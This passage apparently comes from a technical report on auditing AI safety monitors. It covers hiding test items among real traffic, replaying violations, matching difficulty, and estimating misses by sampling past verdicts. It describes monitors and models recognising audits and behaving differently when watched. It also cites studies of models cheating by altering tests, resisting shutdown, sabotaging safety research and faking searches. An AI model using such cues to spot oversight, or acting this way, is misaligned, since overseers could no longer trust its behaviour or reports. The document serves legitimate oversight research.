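The auditor also has to keep test items from causing harm or confusion, because a monitor's flags may go to analysts and its approvals may let a command run. The auditor therefore needs to intercept the verdicts on test items without changing anything the monitor sees.

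### Replaying real violations

Auditors can avoid artificial details by giving the monitor real violations from past traffic, along with the full conversation or session around them. These violations have the format, length and unresolved details of ordinary use. Their difficulty is also realistic, as long as the auditor's collection represents violations in general.

Violations written for an audit are still easy to recognise. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) had an AI model simulate programming sessions to test whether another model would cheat by altering tests. A judge model then compared each simulated session with a real one, and picked the simulated one as real only 4.6% of the time. Supplying genuine system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised this to 32.8%.

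Genuine materials helped much less when the scenario itself was suspicious. In a test of whether a model would resist being shut down, the simulated sessions won almost none of the comparisons even with these materials. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the materials to that version raised it only to 19.3%.

Ordinary tasks can be hard to simulate too. Ahlqvist and colleagues simulated 50 real programming sessions from their first user messages and compared each simulation with the original. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, no single technique brought the win rate to 20%.

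But even a real violation can look like a test. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with one another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged harmful conversations from WildChat to be less realistic than ordinary programming sessions. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. Replay therefore removes the cues that come from inventing transcripts, but it leaves the association between violations and tests. A replayed violation still counts as an audit violation in the one-to-nine ratio.

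Replay depends on known violations, and Anthropic had only 52 for Claude Code's monitor. If the monitor being audited originally flagged most of the violations in the set, the audit will overstate that monitor's sensitivity. Privacy rules and technical limits can also exclude whole kinds of traffic, as in the sample that Williams and colleagues used, and a replay set can't test a monitor on those.

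Old traffic also becomes less representative as users and tools change, but this may matter less than how faithfully the replay reproduces the live system. Williams and colleagues measured both sources of error when they forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour from conversations with GPT-5.2. Their worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. Differences between the replay system and the live product caused most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that a perfect copy of the live system would have reduced their largest error to a factor of about 2.5. An auditor should therefore send replayed items through the monitor's production pipeline, with the same instructions, truncation rules and tool outputs.

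### Choosing between the remedies

The four remedies address different cues, so the right choice depends on how the monitor works in production.

| Remedy | Cue it removes or weakens | Cue it leaves | Cost for 300 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item per call | Unusual numbers of violations or hard cases in view | Anything in the item itself | No filler, but any savings from batching are lost |
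| Dilution to 0.1% | High violation rate within a batch or a long stream | The item itself, and a small excess that a long memory could reveal | Up to 299,700 benign items, or about $600 |
| Spreading at one to nine | The high chance that a recognised violation is a test | Artificial details, and a slight excess over a long period | The time it takes to receive 27 million items |
| Replay of past violations | Invented details and artificial formats | The rarity of violations in real use | Finding, labelling and storing 300 real violations |

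The easiest remedy is to have the monitor judge one item per call, but this is valid only if the monitor works that way in production. Claude Code's monitor sees the session's history, which can show what the user has allowed. An auditor who hid that history would be testing a different monitor, and probably a worse one.

An auditor can also combine these remedies. For a monitor that judges one item per call, the auditor could replay past violations and spread them through live traffic. For one that reads batches, the auditor could put each replayed violation among 49 ordinary items. If 27 million items would take too long to arrive, the auditor has to accept a wider interval or some risk that the monitor will recognize the audit.

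### Matching difficulty

Filler drawn at random from production already has production's difficulty profile. Violations, and any benign items written to resemble them, need separate treatment. The usual method is to divide items into strata (groups) by score and then fill each stratum in production's proportions:

1. Run the monitor on a random sample of production traffic and divide its scores into, say, ten bands.
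2. Record the share of production items in each band. This step requires no labels.
3. Select benign audit items so that each band has the same share as in production.
4. Estimate the corresponding shares for violations from a labelled sample, and select audit violations to match.

The last step can make the audit's sensitivity estimate circular. Suppose the monitor flags every item that scores above 0.5, and 80% of the violations in the labelled sample do. If the auditor selects audit violations to match those scores, about 80% of them will also score above 0.5, so the measured sensitivity will be about 80% because of how the auditor chose the items. The only new information will be whether the monitor's verdicts change in the audit setting. For violations, it is better to form the bands with another model's scores or with disagreement among human labellers, and to use the monitor's own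 scores afterwards as a check. The same circularity affects benign items, but it matters less there because production traffic already gives a good estimate of the false positive rate.

The auditor also needs enough real violations to know what proportions to match. If 20% of a sample of 52 violations are borderline, the true share could be from about 10% to 30%.

Selecting items by a model's score reduces the labelling needed to find rare cases. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tests a language model that identifies paragraphs about wages in a central bank's records of its talks with firms. Few paragraphs concern wages, so the researchers divided them into ten strata by the model's predicted probability, labelled 60 from each, and weighted the results to represent the whole collection. This reduced the spread of the recall (sensitivity) estimate from 0.034 under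 random sampling to 0.014.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested a related method that chooses items with probability proportional to a power of the classifier's score. When they used the square root of the score, 100 labels gave roughly the precision of 1,200 random ones. In both methods, the model scored the items before anyone selected them for labelling, so the selection couldn't affect its judgments. The same is true of sampling a monitor's past verdicts, but in a constructed audit the monitor reads items the auditor has already selected, so the selection can affect its verdicts.

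### Why reweighting is not enough

An auditor with too many hard items could keep them all and reweight the results afterwards. Each item's weight is its group's share of production items divided by that group's share of audit items. Reweighting can correct the estimate, but the monitor has still seen the original mix, which could reveal the audit.

It also costs precision. Suppose an audit contains 1,000 violations, of which 80% are hard, while only 5% of production violations are. Each hard item gets a weight of 0.05/0.80 = 0.0625, and each easy item gets 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision, is

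(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (800 × 0.0625² + 200 × 4.75²) ≈ 221

Giving the 200 easy items 95% of the weight widens the confidence interval. At 80% sensitivity, it is ±5.3 points, compared with ±2.5 points if all 1,000 items are weighted equally.

The auditor could instead keep all 200 easy items and only about 10 of the hard ones. Those 210 items match the production mix and need no weights. Reweighting the full set would raise the effective sample size by only about 11 items, and the monitor would see 790 more hard cases, which could reveal the audit or shift the monitor's threshold.

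The gap between reweighting and matching is smaller when the original set is closer to production. With 250 borderline and 250 blatant violations, and a production share of 20% borderline, reweighting gives an effective sample size of 368. A matched set would contain all 250 blatant violations and about 62 borderline ones, 312 in total. Matching makes the mix realistic but reduces the effective sample size by about 15%.

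Effective sample size is a rule of thumb that treats verdicts on hard and easy items as equally variable. But if a monitor catches 95% of easy violations and 50% of hard ones, its verdicts vary more on the hard ones, so some oversampling of hard violations helps. The next table shows the interval for this monitor's overall production sensitivity, 92.75%, when 5% of production violations are hard and the audit contains 1,000 violations.

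| Hard violations in the audit | 95% interval after any reweighting |
|---|---|
| 80% | ±2.9 points |
| 11% (the most precise mix) | ±1.4 points |
| 5% (matches production) | ±1.5 points |

An audit set with the same mix of easy and hard items as production estimates overall sensitivity almost as precisely as the best possible mix. An auditor who wants only that estimate therefore has little statistical reason to add many hard items.

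Reweighting can't correct for a change in the monitor's behaviour either. If the crowded set makes the monitor catch 98% of easy violations instead of 95%, the reweighted estimate will be nearly three points too high from this change alone. Adding more items of the same kind will narrow the confidence interval but won't remove the error.

### When borderline items are worth their cost

Borderline items are far more valuable when an auditor is comparing two monitors. If both judge the same violations, the standard method is McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which they disagree. Violations that both catch or both miss don't show which monitor is better. If the monitors were equally good, each would be right in about half of the disagreements.

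An audit that produces fewer than six disagreements can't show a significant difference at the usual 5% level, however many items it contains. Five disagreements that all favour one monitor give a p-value of 0.0625 in the exact two-sided test, while six out of six give 0.031. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of authorisation in AI agents, compares results on 45 paired scenarios and reports the smallest detectable effect for each possible number of disagreements, because the number of scenarios alone doesn't determine it.

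Suppose two monitors disagree on 1% of blatant violations and 30% of borderline ones, and the better monitor is right in two-thirds of the disagreements. The power figures below are approximate.

| 300 violations | Expected disagreements | Chance of detecting the better monitor |
|---|---|---|
| All blatant | 3 | Almost none |
| 20% borderline | 20 | 30% |
| All borderline | 90 | 90% |

Pairing reduces the number of items needed even before the auditor adds harder ones. Kotawala analysed 40 comparisons among five open models on public benchmarks. A formula that treats the two models' results as separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test. This difference grows as the models' results become more correlated. But in all seven cases where the models' scores differed by two percentage points or less, the benchmark was too small to detect a gap of that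 size with 80% power.

A paired comparison on borderline items shows which monitor handles those items better, but that monitor could still miss more violations in production if it misses more of the common, blatant ones. The auditor can keep one set with production's mix of items for estimating error rates and a harder set for comparing monitors. If the monitors normally judge one item per call, the other items in the hard set won't affect their verdicts. If they read batches, each borderline violation should appear among ordinary items.

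A monitor whose verdicts vary between runs, as those of Claude Code's monitor do, can disagree even with a copy of itself. These random disagreements tend to favour each monitor equally often, so they don't raise the false positive rate above what the test allows, but they do make a real difference harder to detect. The auditor can reduce this noise by running each monitor several times and comparing the majority verdicts, provided that production also uses a majority. Otherwise, the auditor should average the runs, because a majority vote can make a monitor that catches an item 60% of the time appear to catch it reliably.

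### Checking the finished set

Before using a rebalanced set, an auditor can have a separate model compare the set's items with production items in the paired realism test described earlier. A win rate of 50% means that the model can't tell them apart.

OpenAI's simulated tool use passed such a test, with a win rate of 49.5%, after Williams and colleagues had spent eight rounds alternately improving the simulator and strengthening the judge. Strengthening the judge makes the result more meaningful, because a weak judge would also produce a win rate near 50% by guessing.

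For a monitor's audit set, each pair should match an audit violation with a real violation, or a benign audit item with a benign production item. Otherwise the judge may pick the less harmful item as real, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to do with genuine transcripts. Matching the pairs by violation type and difficulty removes more of these shortcuts. With 400 pairs, the 95% interval around a 50% win rate is about ±5 points.

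Testing only benign items would miss the ones that matter most for sensitivity. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Claude Code's working environment to test whether models would sabotage safety research. AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute. When the researchers ran ordinary tasks from their own colleagues' work in this environment, models could barely tell these sessions from real ones. The best model identified the test 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. But models still identified the sabotage scenarios as tests when they saw them beside real sessions. Souly and colleagues distinguish cues in the environment, such as implausible tool results, from cues in the task itself. Having few environmental cues did not hide the cues in the sabotage tasks.

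A score well below chance can also be a warning, because a judge that reliably mistakes audit items for real ones has found a difference between them. A monitor might notice the same difference and interpret it correctly. An overall score of 50% can also hide problems. If the judge always identifies a fifth of the audit items and mistakes the rest for real ones 62.5% of the time, its average is exactly 50%. The auditor should therefore check win rates for each type of item and replace the items that the judge consistently identifies.

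The audit set must pass this check, because a model that can separate the items has found a cue that the monitor could use too. Passing isn't sufficient, because the monitor may be more capable than the judge or may have seen the audit items in training. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 differed dramatically in their ability to detect tests in the same transcripts. Repeated editing can also produce items that get past one particular judge but might not get past another. The auditor can guard against this by reserving a second judge and a fresh sample of production items for the final check. Ahlqvist and colleagues took a similar precaution when they chose the most realistic of several simulated conversations. They used one set of real transcripts to choose and another to measure the win rate.

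Comparing single items can't detect an unusual mix of items. Replayed violations are real, so they should win half their comparisons with other real violations, even if they make up half of the audit set. If the monitor reads batches or remembers earlier items, the auditor should also have the judge compare whole batches, or run a two-sample test on the monitor's scores.

Kissane and colleagues tried a related version in which the judge looked for one test among many real transcripts. They abandoned it partly because the judge seemed to pick whichever transcript stood out, for example by being longer than the others, which for their purpose was cheating. A monitor with memory could recognise an audit in the same way, so this version is useful here, provided that the real transcripts are a fair sample of what the monitor normally sees.

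## Can auditors check verdicts the monitor has already given in production?

Auditors can wait until the monitor has judged its ordinary traffic, then choose which verdicts to check. The monitor never reads an item that an auditor wrote or selected, so neither the violation rate nor the items' difficulty can reveal the audit. But finding misses takes a lot of checking. In a million items with 100 violations, a monitor with 80% sensitivity leaves 20 misses among the roughly 996,000 items it passes.

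### Sampling after the verdict

Such an audit has four steps:

1. The operator stores every verdict, along with the exact input the monitor read and the monitor's version.
2. The auditor draws a sample of the stored items, giving each one a known chance of selection.
3. People, or another AI model, label the sampled items without seeing the monitor's verdicts.
4. The auditor weights the results to estimate how many errors the whole stream contains.

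The monitor may have learned in training that auditors check past verdicts, but this applies equally to every item it reads, so it has no reason to judge some more carefully than others. It might still mistake a real violation for a test and judge it differently. Because it would do so whether or not auditors later sampled that item, the audit measures its real behaviour.

Labellers can also use what happened next. For example, a colleague's complaint that an agent had deleted their files may settle a case that looked ambiguous when the monitor judged it.

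### Why misses are hard to find

The table shows the million items, with a false positive rate of 0.4%.

| | Violations | Benign items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 4,000 | 4,080 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 995,900 | 995,920 |

Auditors can feasibly label all 4,080 flags. At a minute per flag, this takes about 68 hours and shows that 80 are correct.

The problem is finding misses among the unflagged items. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged items contains 0.2 misses on average, and 82% of such samples contain none, which would lead the auditor to estimate the monitor's sensitivity at 100%. A sample with one miss would imply about 100 misses in total and a sensitivity of 44%. No possible result comes close to the true sensitivity of 80%.

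Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, studied the same problem in social media moderation, where the misses are harmful posts that remain visible. They calculated that estimating a rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value requires labeling about 96,000 randomly chosen items. In the example, the rate among unflagged items is 0.002%, so the same precision would require labeling about 820,000 of the 996,000 unflagged items.

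Auditors can narrow the search with a second scorer, another model that reads the unflagged items and ranks them by how likely they are to be violations. Suppose it places 18 of the 20 misses in its top 1%, which is 9,959 items. Auditors who label 5,000 of those items would find about nine misses, which implies about 18 in the whole top 1%.

### Dividing the labels

Stratified sampling draws separately from each group of items, or stratum, and scales up the results:

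estimated misses = sum over strata of (items in stratum × misses found / items labelled)

If the auditor also labels 5,000 of the remaining 985,961 items, they will almost certainly find no misses among them. The estimate is then 9,959 × 9 / 5,000, or about 18. In about 1% of audits, the second sample will include one of the two remaining misses, which adds 197 to the estimate. The estimate averages the correct 20 over many audits, but in any single audit it will probably be slightly too low and will occasionally be far too high.

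Neyman allocation is the division of labels that minimises the estimate's variance:

labels in stratum h = total labels × N_h σ_h / (sum of N σ over all strata)

N_h is the number of items in the stratum. σ_h is the standard deviation of their labels, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a miss rate p. The next table compares ways of allocating about 10,000 labels.

| Design | Labels in the top 1% | Labels in the rest | Standard error of the estimated misses |
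|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 100 | 9,900 | 44 |
| Equal split | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20 |
| Neyman allocation | 2,300 | 7,700 | 18 |
| Top 1% only | 9,959 | 0 | 0, but always two misses short |

Neyman allocation puts most of the labels in the bottom 99%, where misses are rarest, because that stratum is 99 times as large as the top 1% and contributes most of the uncertainty. An auditor who labelled only the top 1% would find the same 18 misses whether 2 or 200 lay outside it, so that design would be best only if the auditor already knew there were just two.

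An auditor can't calculate the Neyman allocation exactly without knowing the miss rates they want to measure. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro consider it generally infeasible for this reason, and instead allocate labels to each stratum in proportion to its size. Wei and colleagues approximate it with a pilot, labelling a few items from each stratum to estimate σ. They add one imaginary violation and one imaginary benign item to each pilot so that no stratum has an estimated variance of zero. In the example, though, a pilot of 500 items from the larger stratum would find no misses 99.9% of the time, and the imaginary violation would then largely determine the allocation.

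Stratification helped Wei and colleagues less than it does in this example. They sampled visible comments from six Reddit forums, where personal attacks made up between 1.5% and 7% of comments, and needed 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling would have. Their scorer was trained on a different forum. A poor scorer makes a stratified estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people still assign every label.

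### Weights and the need for a floor

The auditor can also give each item its own probability of selection, π, based on its score. Each miss found then counts as 1/π misses:

estimated misses = sum of 1/π over the misses found

Inverse-probability weighting counts an item with a one-in-two chance of selection twice, and one with a one-in-197 chance 197 times. It gives the right answer on average only if every item has some chance of selection, so the auditor needs to set a minimum chance above zero, even for items that the scorer rates as plainly benign.

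Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combined the two methods by sampling according to score within each stratum. They tested this on 342,035 items from a deployed classifier that was wrong 0.44% of the time, and 500 labels gave the same precision as about 3,200 randomly sampled ones. Score-based sampling alone can do much worse when the scores are poor. On a small breast cancer dataset, it was no better than random sampling, but adding strata made it 1.65 times as efficient. In *Needle in a Haystack*, Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) update the selection probabilities as labels arrive, for problems where at most one item in a million belongs to the rare class.

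Unequal weights usually lower the effective sample size, a measure from the statistician Leslie Kish. For the equal split above, the effective sample size of the 10,000 labels is about 5,100, but they estimate the number of misses as precisely as about 46,000 random labels would. The measure reflects only how much the weights vary, not whether the sample is rich in misses, so auditors should also track how many misses they find.

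Even a non-zero floor gives weak protection at this scale. If the auditor labels 5,000 items from the larger stratum and finds no misses, they can say with 95% confidence only that the stratum contains fewer than about 590 misses. Including the 18 misses in the top band, the monitor's sensitivity could be as low as 12%. The nine misses found do, however, make a sensitivity above about 88% unlikely. To rule out more than 20 misses in the larger stratum, the auditor would have to label about 137,000 items without finding a miss. That is more than a year's work for one person, so in practice an AI model has to do most of the labelling.

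### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest, a platform for sharing images, uses weighted sampling and AI labels to estimate the share of views that go to content violating a policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run every day for more than a year. The system measures prevalence, but an auditor could use the same sampling method to estimate a monitor's miss rate too.

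Each piece of content gets a weight:

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is its number of views that day, and s is a risk score from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its policies. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε is the floor. Content without a score gets a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new material stays in the sample. The probability p of drawing an item is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

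The system then estimates prevalence with a ratio:

estimated prevalence = (sum of C × Y / p) / (sum of C / p)

Both sums run over the sampled items, and Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Dividing by p corrects for the oversampling of risky content. The risk scores affect which items the AI labels but are never used as labels.

Dobi and colleagues tested the method on 300,000 simulated items, of which 0.5% were violations. They drew samples of 10,000 items and varied γ, repeating each setting 500 times.

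| γ | Violations in the sample | Effective sample size per label | Width of the 95% interval, relative to γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1.00 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 2 | about 5% | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.01 | 2.9 |

At γ = 4, the sample contains far more violations than at lower values of γ, but a few items with very large weights dominate the estimate. The researchers recommend the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

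They also made the risk scores less accurate, as might happen when a scoring model goes out of date. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, but the intervals widened by up to 63%. Effective sample size hardly changed, which is why Pinterest also tracks the number of violations found. In production, for three policies, violations were 6 to 11 times as common in samples drawn using risk scores as in samples drawn by views alone.

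To audit a monitor this way, the auditor would sample only unflagged items and could count each one equally by setting ν to 0. The risk score should come from a different model, because the monitor would give a low score to a violation it had confidently passed. The auditor would then rarely select that violation, and it would carry a huge weight when they did. Misses are also far rarer than the violations in Pinterest's simulation, at 0.002% of unflagged items in the example, so the intervals would be much wider for the same number of labels.

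### When the labels are wrong

An AI labeller also makes mistakes, and its false positives distort estimates of a low violation rate just as a grader's do. If 0.1% of items are violations, a labeller that catches them all but wrongly flags 0.1% of benign items will flag about as many benign items as violations.

An auditor who knows the labeller's sensitivity r and false positive rate f can recover the true rate with the Rogan–Gladen correction, (measured rate − f) / (r − f), which Lee and colleagues apply to AI judges. If r = 90% and f = 0.1%, a true rate of 0.1% gives a measured rate of 0.19%, which the formula corrects back to 0.1%. But any error in the estimate of f carries over to the corrected rate. If the auditor measured f on 10,000 benign items, the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.17%, however many items the AI labelled. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly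 Bad Judges* (2026) also corrects for a judge's two error rates by combining a small set of human labels with a much larger set from the judge.

The items used to measure r and f must resemble those the labeller processes in production. Riskier or more widely viewed content may be harder to label, so a convenient test set could give the wrong error rates. Pinterest therefore has people check a random subsample of the items its system drew that day, and Dobi and colleagues recommend applying the same weights to these checks. Before using a labeller for a new policy, Pinterest also compares its labels with those of experts and with the majority vote of three human reviewers. Pinterest normally reports uncorrected rates, but applies the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate or when the labeller's bias is large enough to look like a real trend.

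The correction is of little use for a monitor's misses. Among the 995,920 unflagged items, a labeller with a false positive rate of 0.1% would report about 1,000 false misses and at most 20 real ones. Having people check every item the labeller reports would be better, and would take about 17 hours. This removes the false reports but can't recover misses that the labeller overlooked.

Without such checks, a good monitor can look terrible. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated a perfect diagnostic model and 10,000 patients, 10% of whom had the disease. The AI labeller caught every case but wrongly labelled 10% of healthy patients as diseased. Of the 1,900 patients it labelled as diseased, the diagnostic model agreed on only 1,000, so the model's sensitivity appeared to be 53% instead of 100%. (The paper's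 abstract puts the labeller's specificity at 95%, but the results section and the arithmetic both fit 90%.)

Rarer violations make this worse. Suppose the labeller with the 0.1% false positive rate labels all million items in the earlier example. It catches all 100 violations but also reports 1,000 false ones. The monitor would flag 80 of the real violations and, if its errors were unrelated to the labeller's, about four of the false ones. Its sensitivity would appear to be 8% instead of 80%.

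Errors shared by the monitor and the labeller can hide the monitor's mistakes instead. Chavoshi and colleagues calculated the best and worst cases for a model with 80% sensitivity and a labeller that was right 90% of the time. When 30% of patients had the disease, the model's apparent sensitivity ranged from 62% to 82%, depending on how much the model's errors overlapped with the labeller's. Overlap is more dangerous in an audit where people remove the labeller's false reports. If the monitor misses 20 violations and the labeller misses the same 20, the monitor's sensitivity will appear to be 100%.

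### Shared blind spots

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that their errors overlap more when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. This overlap is hard to avoid because an auditor would want the second scorer to be accurate. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites results from one leaderboard where two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

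Adding more models helps less than it would if they judged independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI judges provided only as much information as 2.0 to 2.4 independent ones, and the best single judge outperformed the panel. Using a different kind of model may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by a specialised judging model.

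For example, suppose the second scorer puts 90% of the violations that the monitor caught in its top 1%. It may put a smaller share of the misses there, because the features that misled the monitor may also mislead the scorer. If only 10 of the 20 misses are in the top 1%, an auditor who assumes the 90% rate applies to them will divide 10 by 0.9 and estimate that there are 11 misses. The monitor's sensitivity will then appear to be 88% instead of 80%.

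Comparing the two models' verdicts won't reveal errors they share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that consistent shared errors produce no contradiction, so limits on error based on agreement between models can fail. The random sample of low-scoring items offers some protection only if people label it, and the example needed 137,000 labels to give even a loose limit. User complaints, incident reports and other evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgment can reveal some shared misses with less labeling. Such evidence can't replace sampling, because people don't notice or report every violation. At Pinterest, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

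### Who can do this kind of audit

The audit requires real traffic and the monitor's stored verdicts, which companies usually keep private. Public chat logs can partly replace private traffic for some purposes. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat instead of recent ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often models would misbehave, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. But WildChat doesn't contain the verdicts of a company's monitor. An outside auditor could run the monitor on WildChat, but that would be a constructed audit, with all the cues that can reveal one.

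Regulation could give outsiders some of the results. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation, but doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues show why this matters. A simple keyword filter they tested classified nearly 95% of 1.7 million comments correctly but caught only a third of the toxic ones. They argue that platforms should report precision and recall (sensitivity) instead of accuracy. An operator could also let an outside auditor set the selection probabilities and check the labels, without giving the auditor all its traffic.

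### Violations that have not happened yet

Past verdicts can't show how a monitor would handle a violation that has never occurred. Rare kinds may be absent from even a very large sample. Williams and colleagues calculated that with about 700,000 conversations, their audit could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in more than about 0.003% of conversations. This assumes that at most ten new kinds exist and that the audit always detects a kind that appears at least ten times. For rarer failures, they suggest skewing the sample towards misbehaviour and correcting for the skew afterwards.

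Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this idea to a model's responses. They first showed that a model can produce harmful responses, even if only rarely. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its most predictable answer. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

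To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, if half of the altered model's answers are harmful and those harmful answers have an average weight of 0.0002, the original model's rate is one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would probably contain no harmful ones, but the researchers could estimate rates about this low from 500 of the altered model's answers. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

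The weights can cause the same problem as in Pinterest's simulation. If the altered model rarely gives a kind of harmful answer that the original sometimes gives, those answers get very large weights. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can then collapse, even when harmful answers are common in the sample. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates very low error rates on benchmark questions, limits the weights by drawing some samples from the original distribution. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids using a second model. It samples from the original and repeatedly shifts effort towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure.

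Angell and colleagues need access to the model's weights. They also use an AI judge to decide which answers are harmful, so any kind of harm the judge misses would affect the estimate. Each estimate applies to only one request. For Phi-4, another open model, rewording a request raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the variation between requests. The researchers measure each request's probability p of producing a harmful answer and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest score among n requests tends to rise linearly with ln n, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.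 The method assumes that the test requests and later ones come from the same distribution, so it can't account for a new product feature or a new kind of attack.

These methods estimate how often a model misbehaves, but they don't estimate how often a monitor misses the misbehaviour. An auditor could pass the altered model's harmful answers to the monitor and apply the same weights to its verdicts. But the monitor would again be reading test items, most of them violations, so it could recognise the audit or shift its threshold. Forecasting from real requests avoids showing the monitor anything unusual, but it doesn't measure the monitor's sensitivity to those violations.
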